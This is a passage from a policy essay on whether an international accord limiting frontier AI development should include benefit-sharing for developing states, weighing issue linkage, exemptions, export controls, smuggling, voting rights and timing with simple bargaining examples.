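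Poast's findings are good evidence that linkage can work, but they may not carry over to AI. Of the 308 negotiations in his data for 1815–1945, only 20 included an economic offer, and 12 of those were about trade. None of the talks involved more than five states. Trade also tends to benefit both sides, so both have a reason to continue it, whereas AI benefits would flow mainly one way. Sceptics such as George Downs would also argue that states attach extra issues mostly when they are already close to agreement. Poast compared talks that were alike in military strength, geography and other respects, but this comparison cannot fully capture how badly each government wanted a deal.

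Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, disputes that linkage makes agreements harder to sell at home. She studied US negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, where domestic opposition is strong. She argues that linkage counteracts this opposition by giving other groups a stake in the outcome, and that it works better when an international institution makes the linkage credible. Companies that expect to sell the promised chips and cloud services might similarly support an AI accord. Poast objects that Davis inferred linkage from the setting of the talks instead of observing the offers.

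Keeping an issue off the agenda is also a bargaining tactic. In *To Link or Not to Link?*, McKibben (2014) uses data on climate negotiations to study when states add or remove issues, and describes both as ways for states to shift the outcome in their favour. A frontier state that calls for a narrow agenda may sincerely want a quick agreement, but it also avoids paying for benefit-sharing.

### Promising less

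If governments promise no benefits in an accord, they can't break a promise to deliver them. If they want to offer something, a small promise may be worth more to the recipient than a large one if it is more likely to be kept. In the earlier example, a state that considers all three past promises broken refuses an offer of 10 units if it must give up 4 units to join. If it thought a promise of 5 units was 90 per cent likely to be kept, it would value that promise at 4.5 units and accept.

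The state would have some reason for this confidence, because the payer gains less by defaulting on a smaller bill. Governments have paid into the IAEA's small assistance fund far more reliably than they met the climate finance goal.

A series of small promises might also repair a bad record. By the method used earlier to score the three promises, two kept promises would raise the state's estimate from 2/7 to 4/9, enough for it to accept the offer of 10. But keeping a small promise is weaker evidence that the payer would keep a large one. If each small promise counts as only a quarter of an observation, the payer has to keep six before the state would accept. A small sum can also be insufficient even when it is paid reliably, as the Group of 77 repeatedly tells the IAEA.

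A better option may be to reduce the accord's burden on developing states through exemptions, which take effect at once and need no funding. Belfield would leave small-scale computing mostly unregulated. If Scher and colleagues raised their threshold from 16 H100s to 100, the largest exempt cluster would still need about 117 days to reach the training limit.

But even an exemption can be withdrawn. The draft lets a technical body change many of its definitions unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. If training methods keep improving, small clusters will become more dangerous and members will have good reason to lower the threshold again.

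### What developing states lose anyway

A narrow accord still imposes burdens on states that build no frontier AI. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Before withdrawing, a member must disable its larger clusters or remove them from its territory. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb facilities in any country that they credibly believe is developing superintelligence.

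Penalties like these could bring states in without a side payment. In the first bargaining example, joining without a side payment left a developing state 6 units worse off. If the accord goes ahead anyway, an outsider still gets the 4 units of protection from catastrophe. But if export controls impose a loss of 12 units, it ends up 8 worse off, so it does better to join. The accord then has a member that would have preferred no accord and has a strong reason to leave or cheat if another source of chips appears.

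Belfield acknowledges that the controls give outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, develop their own supply chains and find ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Data centres can also move to states outside the accord, and a downloaded model can move anywhere. Excluded states may join rival institutions, and 29 countries have already signed up to China's AI organisation. That would be less of a threat if China were a founding member of the accord and applied the same limits in both the accord and its own organisation.

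The lack of a vote may cause as much resentment as the lack of money. In the draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, so the United States and China could, without Kenya's consent, change what a Kenyan university may do. Other members can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Giving them a stronger role would meet one of the Group of 77's main demands and cost almost nothing, although it could slow decisions.

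Governments could instead put the benefits in a separate agreement. Scher and colleagues expect different treaties to cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. The safety limits would then survive a budget dispute, but a supplier that stopped paying would lose nothing under the accord. Recipients could still link the two agreements informally, since McGinnis allows for players who cooperate in one game only while the other side cooperates in another. But a developing state that stopped inspections over a missed payment would break the accord and could lose its chips. A default on benefits would affect the accord only if the recipients were strong enough to retaliate, and most are not. A separate agreement suits benefits that suppliers want to provide anyway, such as cloud services they hope to sell.

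### When each position is stronger

The case for leaving benefits out depends heavily on how long linkage would delay the limits. Suppose negotiating benefits takes two extra years, and each year without limits carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Linkage then adds about 2 percentage points of risk at the start. If the wider membership it brings lowers the later risk by 0.2 points a year, making up for the delay takes ten years, or four years if the reduction is 0.5 points a year.

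The case for leaving benefits out is strongest if dangerous AI systems could arrive soon and only a few states have enough chips to build them. It also depends on chip-supplying states enforcing export controls, and on research restrictions slowing the fall in the computation needed to build such systems. The case is stronger still if the legislature of a state that would pay for the benefits is unwilling to approve them, because a treaty that included them might then fail altogether.

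Linkage is the better choice if small clusters could become dangerous within a few years, or if the states that matter have other suppliers or, like India, might build advanced systems themselves. It also makes more sense when the benefits cost the payers much less than a breakdown of the accord would, and when the payers can deliver much of the benefits in advance.

Governments could start with a narrow accord and negotiate benefits once havens become a concern. In Scher and colleagues' hypothetical timetable, however, arrangements for pooling AI resources come before the binding limits. Pooling first is safer for developing states, because if the limits come first, export controls may leave them with few chips to bargain over by the time their cooperation matters.
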